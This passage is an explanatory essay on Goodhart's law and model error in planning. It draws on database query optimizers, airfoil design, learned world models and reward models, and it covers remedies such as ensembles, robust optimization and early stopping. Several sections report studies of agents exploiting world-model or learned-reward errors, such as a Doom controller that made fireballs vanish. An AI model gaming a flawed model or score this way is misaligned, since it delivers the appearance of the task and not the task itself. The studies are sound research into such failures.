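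In these theorems, apart from one worst case, the size of the error doesn't depend on how good the option is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and distinguish three outcomes. In the benign form, the measure loses its correlation with the goal among the selected options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays short of its maximum. In the strong form, it sinks to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case where further selection makes the goal worse.)

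Majka and El-Mhamdi find that Goodhart's law takes its benign form when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, whether or not the two are related. Under strong selection, the goal then rises by a fixed share of each further rise in the measure. If the goal and error are unrelated, that share is the weight w from the Bayesian correction. For plans like B, w is 0.8, so a plan forecast to save another 10 will actually save another 8. The share is smaller if the plans with the largest true savings also tend to have the errors that overstate savings the most.

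In one example of the strong form, the error is heavy-tailed, the goal has a lighter tail, and the worst options have the largest errors. Strict selection on the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. The goal declines faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent cases suggest. The example is deliberately constructed, but it shows that a planner needs to know which plans have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

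Neither paper measures the errors of working models, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in practice. A planner who has any reason to suspect them should not rely on the normal correction. In the example with gross errors, it would raise a forecast of 40 only to 70, for a plan that costs 100 on average. It is safer to recheck any forecast that lies far below the rest before acting on it. (Heavy tails also weaken some penalties on unusual plans, as a later section explains.)

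### Database queries, where the true cost is measurable

Planners can seldom observe the cost of a plan they rejected, but in a database system a researcher can run the rejected plans and time them. To find the actors who appeared in highly rated films from certain years, for example, the system has to join several tables, which it can do in many orders. Every order gives the same answer, but some take far longer than others. The system's query optimizer predicts how many rows each step will produce, converts those numbers into an estimated cost and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The row predictions act as the simulator, and the conversion acts as the cost function.

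Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015), in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, compared the row counts estimated by five database systems with the true counts, using 113 queries on real data from the Internet Movie Database. The typical estimate was nearly exact for single tables, but errors grew quickly as queries combined more tables, and errors by a factor of a thousand were routine. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system, 16 per cent of estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more after one join, 32 per cent after two and 52 per cent after three. The best of the five systems did only somewhat better, with 36 per cent after three joins.

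Most of the systems tended to underestimate result sizes. Leis and colleagues trace this to the systems' assumption that conditions are independent. Suppose 5 per cent of the cars in a table are Hondas and 1 per cent are Accords. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.05 per cent for Honda Accords, but every Accord is a Honda, so the true figure is 1 per cent, twenty times as high. Each further join can introduce another such error, which multiplies the earlier ones.

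Leis and colleagues measured how much the errors slowed queries. They gave PostgreSQL each system's row estimates in turn and ran the plans it chose, then gave it the true row counts and compared the running times. The table shows the results for PostgreSQL's own estimates and for those of the most and least accurate commercial systems, which the study does not name.

| Slowdown compared with true row counts | PostgreSQL | Most accurate | Least accurate |
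|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 times | 65% | 78% | 53% |
| 2 to 10 times | 25% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 to 100 times | 5.3% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| More than 100 times | 5.3% | 7.1% | 25% |

These slowdowns are a form of regret, and for most queries they are small compared with the estimation errors that cause them. A bad estimate does little harm if it concerns a step that takes little time, or if the estimates for the alternative plans have similar errors. Most of the harm comes from a few queries. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019), a later study of the same queries, found that 20 bad plans doubled the running time of the whole set. Improving accuracy on typical queries doesn't reliably prevent such cases, since the most accurate system had more slowdowns above a factor of 100 than PostgreSQL did.

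Most of the queries that failed to finish in a reasonable time used a nested-loop join, which compares every row of one table with every row of another. This is fast for a handful of rows and extremely slow for many. PostgreSQL chose it because the estimated row count was very low, but the true count was higher. Leis and colleagues point out that the optimizer would choose this method at an estimated cost of 1,000,000 over a safer one at 1,000,001.

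*Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up ten years later, describes an even clearer case from an IBM project that corrected estimates with the results of past queries. Suppose the optimizer runs a plan with a forecast cost of 60 and measures a true cost of 100. An untried plan has a forecast of 70 and a true cost of 500. After the correction, the untried plan has the lower estimate, so the optimizer switches to it. Database researchers call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". Correcting only the plans that have already run steers the search towards the remaining underestimates.

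The slowdowns reflect more than the optimizer's curse. The curse occurs even when forecasts are unbiased, but these forecasts were already too low before any plan was selected. The bias can also go the other way. Leis and colleagues report that on a newer and much larger set of queries, optimizers tended to overestimate row counts as the number of joins grew. In the 2018 journal version of their study, they also say that their exact figures may not carry over to other workloads.

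In the experiments, the simulator's errors in estimating row counts caused much more regret than the cost function did. With true row counts, a cost function that only counted rows produced plans that ran 34 per cent faster than those from PostgreSQL's elaborate one. Replacing the estimated row counts with true ones produced a much larger gain.

Better inputs did not always help, however. PostgreSQL also underestimated how many distinct values a column contained, which happened to push its row estimates up. When Leis and colleagues supplied the correct numbers, the row estimates fell further below the truth. They suspect that the most accurate commercial system deals with the bias more directly, by raising its estimates as a query adds conditions, because the conditions are less and less likely to be independent. Like the Bayesian correction, this adjustment grows as the forecast becomes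 less reliable.

Leis and colleagues removed most of the slowdown caused by poor row-count estimates without improving the estimates. They banned nested-loop joins that lacked an index (a lookup structure that finds matching rows quickly), which made no query slower. They also let the system resize its working tables while a query ran, so the tables' size no longer depended on the estimate. After both changes, fewer than 4 per cent of the queries took more than twice as long as they did with true row counts.

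Adding more indexes then gave the optimizer more plans to choose from, and the share of queries that took at least twice as long as they would have with the best plan rose to 40 per cent. Most queries still ran faster than before, because the new indexes made much better plans possible. The optimizer's regret, which is the gap between its chosen plan and the best one, grew even though its true costs fell.

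Newer estimators that learn from data are often more accurate on these queries, but few commercial systems have adopted them. Leis and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost of training and partly to unpredictability. Users quickly complain when a query slows down but rarely notice when one speeds up, so a method that improves average performance can still be unacceptable. For the same reason, they recommend that an optimizer consider the full range of a plan's possible costs and reject a plan that looks slightly cheaper if it would be far slower when its row estimate is too low.

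## Why a strong search leaves the region where the model is accurate

The optimizer's curse occurs even if a model is equally accurate for every plan, but real models rarely are. They tend to be most accurate on plans like the ones people have already tried, and minimizing cost does not keep the search near those plans. Extremal Goodhart is the failure that results when the search moves to plans where the model is less accurate.

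The risk that a search leaves the region where the model is accurate grows with the number of variables the planner can set. Suppose past plans cover the middle 90 per cent of the range of each variable. With two variables, 81 per cent of the possible combinations lie within those limits, but with 40 variables only 1.5 per cent do. A search over all 40 will almost certainly end up outside the limits unless it is constrained.

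### Too simple a model, or a new regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In the first, model insufficiency, the planner uses a simple relation that is nearly right for the recorded plans, but the search moves to plans where what the relation leaves out matters. Their example from machine learning is a model that omits the higher powers of a variable because those terms are small in the observed range.

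Suppose a farm's cost per tonne of wheat is 100 − 4x + 0.2x², where x is the number of bags of fertiliser per hectare, and the farm has never used more than two bags. At two bags the last term adds only 0.8, which is easy to miss among the differences between fields. The planner drops that term and uses 100 − 4x.

| Bags per hectare | Model cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 92.8 |
| 4 | 84 | 87.2 |
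| 10 | 60 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 |

If the farm's equipment can spread at most four bags, planning with the model leads to a good choice, even though four bags is twice what anyone has tried. If the equipment can spread 20, the plan chosen with the model uses all 20, and the wheat then costs as much as it would with no fertiliser. That plan has a regret of 20 and a disappointment of 80.

The second form is a change of regime, where the relation changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed its makers designed it for. Suppose such gauges can't register more than 30 metres per second, and a company wants to build wind turbines where the storms are mildest. Gauges at two sites both show a strongest gust of 30, but the real gusts were 31 at one site and 50 at the other. Turbines at the second site must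 withstand 2.6 times the force, because the force of wind rises with the square of its speed.

The two forms require different evidence. With enough careful trials of up to two bags, the farm could find the missing 0.8 and correct its model without leaving the familiar range. But the company could not learn how the gauge behaves above 30 metres per second from any number of readings below that speed. It would need to test the gauge at higher speeds or know something about how it works.

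### A wing with a bump for every test

A search can also over-optimise when the simulator is sound, if the cost function tests each plan under only a few conditions. Drela (1998) gives a detailed example in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*. He used an optimiser to look for a better airfoil, or wing cross-section, than the one he had designed in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus.

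The optimiser changed the airfoil's shape by adding waves to its surface and choosing the height of each one. Each extra wave added a free parameter and allowed finer detail. A flow simulator then calculated the drag. When Drela fixed only the lift, the optimiser soon produced a very thin airfoil that nobody could build. After several attempts he settled on constraints that included the thickness at two places, the angles at the front and back edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch nose-down. He had to constrain the pitching tendency because the optimiser kept increasing it, which would have required a heavier structure.

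Drela first minimised the drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. The lift coefficient relates a wing's lift to its area and the speed of the air, and an aircraft needs a higher one to fly slowly. With 40 free parameters, the drag at 1.25 fell by 13 per cent. Drela then calculated the drag at other lift coefficients and found that, as he added parameters, the range with any benefit shrank almost to nothing. In practical terms, the airfoils became considerably worse.

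The cause was a bump that the optimiser had added to the wing's surface. At low speeds, the smooth layer of air next to a wing can separate from the surface, turn turbulent and reattach further back. The pocket underneath, called a separation bubble, adds drag. The bump filled this bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated at the bump and formed a bigger bubble than a smooth wing would have had. At higher lift, the air turned turbulent well ahead of the bump, friction rose rapidly and the wing soon stalled.

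Drela tried to remedy this by minimising a weighted average of the drag at several lift values.

| Lift values sampled | Free parameters | Bumps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | 13% less drag at 1.25, worse in practice than the original |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | still worse in practice, but less so |
| six, from 0.8 to 1.6 | 90 | 6 | a slight improvement over part of the range, if denser sampling removed the bumps |

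Each bump sat where the bubble formed at one of the sampled lift values, and the drag rose again between those values. Drela doubted that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen the six-bump airfoil. It also had curves that would have been hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft, so he expected to have to optimize again with new constraints.

He blamed how he had formulated the problem, because the optimiser had solved it correctly. The aircraft needed low drag over a range of lift values, but the cost function sampled only one. His results support this view, because the simulator predicted low drag at a lift value of 1.25 and high drag on either side. A designer could therefore find the fault by running the simulator at more lift values.

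For a conventional smooth airfoil, drag changes gradually with lift, so the drag at one lift value is a reasonable substitute for the drag across the range. The search found shapes whose drag does not change gradually, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart. It is also a case of an omitted cost, because the objective left out the drag at every other lift value. That omission did little harm until the optimiser could shape details as small as the bubble. The nail factory's count failed in the same way once the manager could choose a smaller mould.

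Drela found the same pattern in a jet airfoil at Mach 0.74, or 74 per cent of the speed of sound. With the thickness fixed at one point, the optimiser cut drag by 40 per cent, partly by thinning the rest of the load-bearing section. When he constrained the strain in the structure instead, drag still fell by 37 per cent and the shock wave over the wing disappeared. But the new airfoil had considerably more drag than the original at lower speeds, and its drag rose rapidly above Mach 0.74.

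Sampling more speeds worked better for the jet than sampling more lift values had for Daedalus. Drela optimised over four Mach numbers, from 0.68 to 0.76, and considered the result an attractive improvement on the original airfoil. The new airfoil still had significant bumps at the four shock positions, but they were much less severe than those on the Daedalus airfoil. He recommends optimisation for problems like this one, where the design has to work under several conditions, and for problems where outside constraints leave few free parameters.

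### How many conditions to sample

Drela suggested that the number of sampled conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of free parameters. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range* that the sampled conditions must outnumber the free parameters.

Suppose a shape has m free parameters and the designer samples r conditions. At the optimum, the weighted slopes of the r drag values cancel, so they point in at most r − 1 independent directions. If r is no larger than m, there is at least one direction in which every sampled drag has zero slope. A small step of size t in that direction raises the sampled drags by at most an amount proportional to t². At an unsampled condition, the drag usually has a nonzero slope in that direction, so a step the right way lowers it by an amount proportional to t. For small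 steps, this reduction is much larger than the increase in the sampled drags, but the optimiser doesn't take the step because its objective includes only the sampled drags.

In the simplest case, a design has one parameter, x, and its avoidable drag at speed M is (x − M)². A designer who samples only speed 1 will choose x = 1, which leaves an avoidable drag of 1 at speed 2. Moving x to 1.1 would add 0.01 at speed 1 and remove 0.19 at speed 2. The same arithmetic applies to a small omitted cost.

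With 90 free parameters, the designer would need at least 91 sampled conditions, about fifteen times as many as Drela's six. Drela notes that the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of conditions, so the alternative is to allow fewer parameters (a later section covers such limits). The proof by Li and colleagues only sets a minimum, so 91 conditions might not be enough. They also show that minimising the worst drag among the sampled conditions, instead of the average, is prone to the same problem.

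### A learned game with harmless monsters

Drela's simulator used equations of fluid flow, which apply to strange shapes as well as ordinary ones. A world model is a simulator learned from data, usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Little constrains its predictions for situations that the data don't cover. Researchers use the term "model exploitation" for cases where a planner scores well because of a world model's errors.

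Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give a well-known early example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, using a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. They trained a world model on 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model and tested it in the real game.

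They could adjust the randomness of the learned game through a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse than chance. A researcher who chose the temperature by the learned game's scores would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst real result.

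*World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the study, explains what happened at 0.10. With so little randomness, the model never switched from a state without fireballs to one with them, so the monsters never shot, whatever the player did. The search contributed little to this failure of the simulator. Almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100, so selecting for a high score in the learned game didn't favor controllers that could dodge.

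In their first experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber also saw a failure that depended on the search. The controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some rounds, and when a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. They attribute such failures mainly to policies that reach states unlike the training data, as in extremal Goodhart. They add that their controller could read the world model's internal state, which made the model's errors easier to find.

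More randomness made these tricks less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less. The result comes from one game and small networks, and scores varied widely between rounds (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes more generally from this case that an agent trained in a world model optimises against the quirks of a neural network.

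### Longer searches with recent world models

World models have improved greatly since 2018, but Tian, Wen and Li found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) that searching them for longer can still make plans worse. They tested three published world models that predict the results of a sequence of actions. In one task, Wall, the planner has to move from one room to another through a door. It draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws new sequences that resemble those. The standard search repeats this for 30 rounds.

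Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round of the search. On Wall, the share of plans that reached the goal rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan from the standard search failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with 16 per cent on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

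One precaution is to forbid any action outside the range of the training data. This reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent, but it made no difference on the cube task, because almost all the actions were already within the range. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Checking each variable separately therefore doesn't show whether the whole plan resembles the training data.

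The failures were also hard to detect from the predicted states. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, and for 95 per cent of those on the cube task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The plans had left the region where the model was accurate, but the model still predicted ordinary outcomes. On all 82 problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

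*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports one such error. When a simulated robot's grasp missed a cube, the world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. Better search can't correct this error, so the researchers retrained the model on the failures.

A learned cost function can fail in the same way even when the simulator is perfect. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) let a simulated robot plan with the exact physics of its environment but scored its plans with a neural network trained on human preferences. For one task, opening a drawer, the researchers supplied the preferences themselves by watching pairs of clips and choosing the better one. When they expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking about 98 per cent of the time.

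The planner started from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With the gentlest search, the planner still opened the drawer every time, but with harder search it failed in all 20 runs. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the learned score with the true one, the planner did better than the policy it started from, so the learned score caused the failures. Across their tasks, harder search reduced the true return by up to 76 per cent, even though the scorers still matched 75 to 97 per cent of the preferences kept back for testing.

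That accuracy is an average over recorded behaviour. The planner compares its own proposals, and after a hard search only the few with the highest scores matter. Bakshi and Bose consider a planner that picks plans at random, with odds that favour high scores. They prove that searching slightly harder improves the true result only as long as the learned and true scores are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours. A scorer can agree with nearly all the human preferences and still lack that correlation.

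### Planners with a small gap

These failures are common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point in the search. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, and two of those lost none.

Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation in *Dream-MPC* and found little sign of it. Their planner takes five action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that most improves its predicted return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. On a task of swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright, the predicted returns were quite close to the actual returns.

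They suggest two probable reasons. The planner plans only a short way ahead, so errors have little time to build up, and it replans at every step, so it can correct for a wrong prediction as soon as it observes the result. In a separate analysis, they add that their planner stays close to the policy's own actions, so it is less likely to use the model to evaluate unfamiliar ones.

All three reasons concern how the planner uses its model, but the planner also does very little search. The version that Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation evaluates the model 75 times per step, compared with 120,000 for an older planner in the same tests. When they tried longer horizons and more rounds of adjustment on a different version, performance sometimes fell, which they think may be due to model error. They measured the gap between predicted and actual returns on only one task, and a small gap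 means little disappointment but doesn't rule out regret.

Researchers disagree about whether the type of search matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) argues that a gradient-based planner often proposes action sequences unlike any in the training data, because it chooses actions only to improve the score. But *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners with planners that sample at random and found that all of them overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount. With a horizon of ten steps, the overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19. It also found no evidence that adding gradients to a sampling planner increased exploitation of the model's errors. The researchers had expected some overestimation because they had fitted one part of the model towards the better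 outcomes in its data.

### Policies ranked in the wrong order

In these experiments, each planner found a particular error or failed to find one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when a harmful error exists at all. It compares policies, which give the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value is its average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A world model is exploitable if some policy A has a higher value than some policy B in the world but a lower value in the model.

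The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, provided that neither the world nor the model gives every policy the same value. Unless the model and the world rank all the policies in such a set alike, the set contains a pair that they rank in opposite orders. This holds even if the set contains only policies within a small margin of the best, so a planner can't avoid the problem by ignoring bad policies.

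The proof compares slopes. Suppose two of a policy's probabilities, x and y, can change freely. Raising x by 0.01 adds 1 to the policy's value in both the world and the model, while raising y by 0.01 adds 1 in the world and 1.1 in the model. Lowering x by 0.0105 and raising y by 0.01 then changes the value by −1.05 + 1 = −0.05 in the world and by −1.05 + 1.1 = +0.05 in the model, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

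Wherever the direction of steepest improvement in the model differs from that in the world, some small step improves the policy in the model and makes it worse in the world. The only way to rule out such steps is for the two directions to match at every policy in the set. The paper shows that if they match throughout even a small region, they match everywhere, and the model and the world then rank all policies alike. With a short list of separate policies, an imperfect model can still rank them all correctly, because the differences between policies may be larger than the model's errors.

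*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that any reversal caused by a wrong simulator can be restated as one caused by a wrong reward (a cost with the sign reversed). Suppose the model wrongly ranks policy B above policy A. A researcher can keep the true simulator, count how often each policy takes each action in each state, and set the reward for that action in that state to B's count minus A's. B then scores higher than A under the correct simulator. This reproduces the reversal for that one pair, but it need not match the model's values for other policies.

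Some faults in a cost function can't come from errors in the simulator, so improving the simulator won't repair them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing the left button, whatever the state, and the planner's reward is 1 for pressing the right one. The two rewards rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. No error in the simulator could cause this reversal, since the reward depends only on the button and the simulator predicts only what happens next.

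### How far ahead a planner can look

Errors matter more over a longer horizon because the planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how long the horizon can be for a given error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest value a policy can have. For γ = 0.9, both are 10.

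The model's error, δ, is the largest amount by which it can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step, in any state and for any action. The tolerated reversal, ε, is how far the world and the model may disagree about a pair. A reversal exceeds ε if the world prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. No such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

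H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerated reversal of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

The formula follows from a known limit on how far a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the world. With an effective horizon of h, the difference is at most

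B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If one policy's true cost is lower than another's by more than ε, but its simulated cost is higher by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this is impossible when B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

The paper also gives an example that reaches this limit. A machine earns 1 at every step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. In the world, the green button is safe and the red button breaks the machine with probability 0.01. The model swaps the buttons. With a horizon of 11, always pressing green is worth 11 in the world and always pressing red is worth 10, while in the model the values are swapped. The reversal is exactly 1. With a horizon of 101 and the same error of 0.01, the values are 101 and 50.5, so choosing red would halve the machine's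 earnings.

A tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, falling from about 9 per cent of the most a policy can earn at a horizon of 11 to about 1 per cent at 101. If the planner instead keeps the tolerance at 9 per cent, the formula for B allows a horizon of 1 + 0.1/δ. An error of 0.01 still allows a horizon of 11, but an error of 0.0001 now allows 1,001. Ten times the horizon therefore needs about a hundred times the accuracy if the tolerance stays at 1, but only about ten times if it stays at 9 per cent of the maximum.

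The guarantee is hard to use with a learned model, because δ is the model's largest error in any state. If a model assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome in a single rare state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerated reversal of 1 is 2, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robots.

Beyond the safe horizon, the theorem doesn't show that a given planner will find a reversal, or that the reversal will be large. Two nearly identical models may differ only on pairs as close as those in the example with x and y. Even a large reversal does no harm if the planner would never choose either plan. Suppose three plans have true costs of 10, 50 and 90, and the model assigns them costs of 10, 90 and 50. The model reverses the last two by a wide margin, but the planner picks the first, so its regret is zero.

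## Limiting how far the planner optimises

A search can reach the best plan and then move past it to a worse one. Suppose the warehouse has always ordered two pallets at a time, and the planner raises the order step by step. Going from two pallets to five cuts the weekly model cost from 52 to 25 and the weekly true cost from 58 to 40. If the planner continues to ten pallets, the model cost falls further, to 20, but the true cost rises to 50. The planner can't detect the turning point from the model's figures, because the model cost is still falling.

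Whether stopping early helps also depends on where the search starts. If the warehouse had been ordering 20 pallets, the search would have reduced the order to 10 and the true cost from 85 to 50. Stopping that search early would only have left the true cost higher.

Planners can limit a search in several ways, all of which risk giving up real savings along with the false ones.

### Staying near tested plans

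The simplest limit allows only plans within a set distance of a reference plan. If the reference plan is the warehouse's order of two pallets, a planner who may at most double it will choose four, at a true cost of 41. If the planner may order up to five times as much, the limit has no effect and the planner will choose ten. The planner can't work out the right distance from the model, because it depends on where the model is wrong.

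The planner can also restrict which features of the plan may change. Drela's optimiser needed dozens of free parameters to shape the bumps on its airfoils, so allowing only a few makes such bumps harder to produce. A designer can use records of past plans to help choose which parameters to keep.

Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) use both limits in *Back on Track* to improve a robot policy they cannot alter. A monitor estimates how close the policy is to finishing its task. When progress stalls, a planner takes the policy's next ten actions, tries variations on them in a world model, carries out the first five actions of the best variation and returns control to the policy. The ten actions contain 60 numbers, six per action, but the planner varies them only along the 13 combinations that explain 98 per cent of the variation in recorded actions. Looking only ten actions ahead also gives prediction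 errors less time to build up, the same concern that motivates the safe horizon.

Crosby and colleagues tested their restricted search on ten simulated kitchen tasks, after changing the starting positions so that the policy often failed. Over 3,000 paired trials, the success rate rose from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent. The planner succeeded in 369 of the roughly 820 trials that would have failed without it, but failed in 102 that would have succeeded. They report that the restricted search reduces model exploitation without eliminating it. In one task, the world model sometimes predicted that the robot would grasp a thin wine bottle firmly, but the robot tipped it over, and the success rate fell by one percentage point.

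On four of the tasks, they also compared the planner with two methods that train a replacement policy from the recordings. The original policy succeeded 65 per cent of the time and the planner 81 per cent. The replacements succeeded 40 and 42 per cent of the time, partly because the recordings contain little variety to learn from. When the planner varied its actions with generic smooth noise instead of the recorded combinations, its success rate fell to 76 per cent. These comparisons support keeping the policy and choosing search directions from data, but they don't test how far from the policy's actions the planner should look.

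### Charging for disagreement between models

A fixed distance treats all unfamiliar plans alike, although a model may predict some of them well. Several models fitted separately to the same records give a rough indication of which ones. They tend to agree where the records are plentiful and to differ where each has to extrapolate. The planner can therefore minimise

average model cost + λ × spread of the models' costs

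where λ sets the charge for disagreement. Suppose three models put plan A at 60, 80 and 100, and plan B at 86, 88 and 90. The averages are 80 and 88, and the standard deviations are 20 and 2. Without a charge the planner picks A, but with λ = 1 the scores are 100 and 90, so it picks B. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.44.

The Bayesian correction moves a forecast towards the usual cost of such plans, so it can lower the forecast, whereas a penalty for disagreement can only raise it. The penalty makes the planner cautious, so the planner will sometimes reject a plan with a lower true cost because the records contain little information about that plan.

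Two methods from 2020 applied this idea to planning with learned simulators. *MOPO*, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the simulator's estimated uncertainty from the predicted reward at each step. *MOReL*, by Kidambi and colleagues, is stricter and treats the run as ending with a heavy penalty wherever its models disagree by more than a threshold.

Some recent planners use several models without penalising disagreement between them. Crosby and colleagues average five networks' estimates of the robot's progress. When they used a single network, success on four tasks fell from 82 to 74 per cent. Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks, whereas a penalty for disagreement steers the planner away from plans where those errors are large.

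Neither helps with an error that all the models share. If none of the warehouse's models includes spoilage, they all predict a cost of 20 for orders of ten pallets, and the charge is zero. Most of the failing plans that Tian and colleagues examined led to predicted outcomes that looked ordinary, which is another reason for caution. Models could still disagree about which ordinary outcome to expect, but only if they don't all make the same mistake.

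### Guarding against a range of parameters

Sometimes the planner knows which numbers are doubtful. It can then give each a range and choose the plan with the lowest cost in the worst case:

minimum over x of [maximum over p of m(x, p)]

Here p stands for the uncertain parameters and m is the model cost. Planners call this robust optimisation. It has the same form as the minimax rule for an enemy attack, with the parameters in place of the enemy.

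Suppose the warehouse planner allows for storage costs from 2 to 10 per pallet per week. The worst case is always 10, so the planner minimises 100/x + 5x and orders about four and a half pallets. The true cost is 40.25, so the regret falls from 10 to 0.25. With a range of only 1.5 to 2.5, the planner would order about nine pallets, at a true cost of 47.

The wide range works because spoilage costs rise with the stock, as they would if storage were more expensive. Suppose instead that fruit never spoils and the simulator omits damage during unloading, which costs 60 per order. The true cost is then 400/x + x, and the best order is 20 pallets, at a cost of 40. Ordering ten costs 50, and the robust plan costs 94. A range protects against errors in the number it covers and against omitted costs that have the same effect as changing that number, but it can increase the loss from other omissions.

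The robust plan also costs more than necessary when the model is right. If storage really costs 2 and the model omits nothing, the firm pays 26.8 a week when it could have paid 20.

In many industrial problems, robustness raises the cost much less. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust Solutions of Linear Programming Problems Contaminated with Uncertain Data*, studied 90 linear programs, problems where the cost and all the limits are weighted sums of the variables. The best solution usually lies exactly on several limits, so a small error in the data can push it over one. For example, the plan a = 1, b = 1 just satisfies the limit 10,000a − 9,999b ≤ 1. If the first number is really 10,001, an error of 0.01 per cent, the left side becomes 2, twice what the limit allows. In 13 of the 90 problems, errors of that size could make the optimal solution break a limit by 50 per cent or more. The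 robust solutions had almost the same cost as the optimal ones.

### Stopping early

In the model, the saving per further pallet is 100/x² − 1 for an order of x pallets, which falls from 24 at two pallets to 3 at five and zero at ten. Once this saving is smaller than the rise in omitted costs per pallet, enlarging the order raises the true cost. A planner who believes that omitted costs rise by at most 3 per pallet should therefore stop at five, the best order. The belief needn't be exact. A planner who assumes a maximum rise of 8 stops at 3.3 pallets, with a true cost of 43.3, and one who assumes 1 stops at 7.1, with a true cost of 42.4. Both are well below the true cost of 50 that results from searching all the way to ten.

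In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a similar rule for policies. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction through it. A search that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves along that face.

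The true value can start to fall when the search reaches a limit and turns to follow it, as happened at the edge of the disc of plans. Suppose the planner again counts only x, but the true value is x + 0.8y, neither x nor y can be negative, and x + y/2 cannot exceed 1. From x = 0, y = 1, the search raises x to 0.5, and the true value rises from 0.8 to 1.3. The search then follows the limit to x = 1, y = 0, and the true value falls to 1.

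Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between the proxy and true rewards by the angle θ between their directions. If θ is below 90 degrees, following the proxy's direction at first improves both rewards. Once the search reaches a face of the feasible region, it can no longer follow that direction, and its new direction may reduce the true reward. They therefore stop the search as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the rate it would have in the proxy's own direction.

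In the example, the angle is about 39 degrees, and its sine is 0.62. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 0.45 along the limit, so the rule stops the search at the turn. If y had a weight of 0.3, the angle would be 17 degrees and its sine 0.29, so the rule would let the search continue, and the true value would rise from 0.8 to 1.

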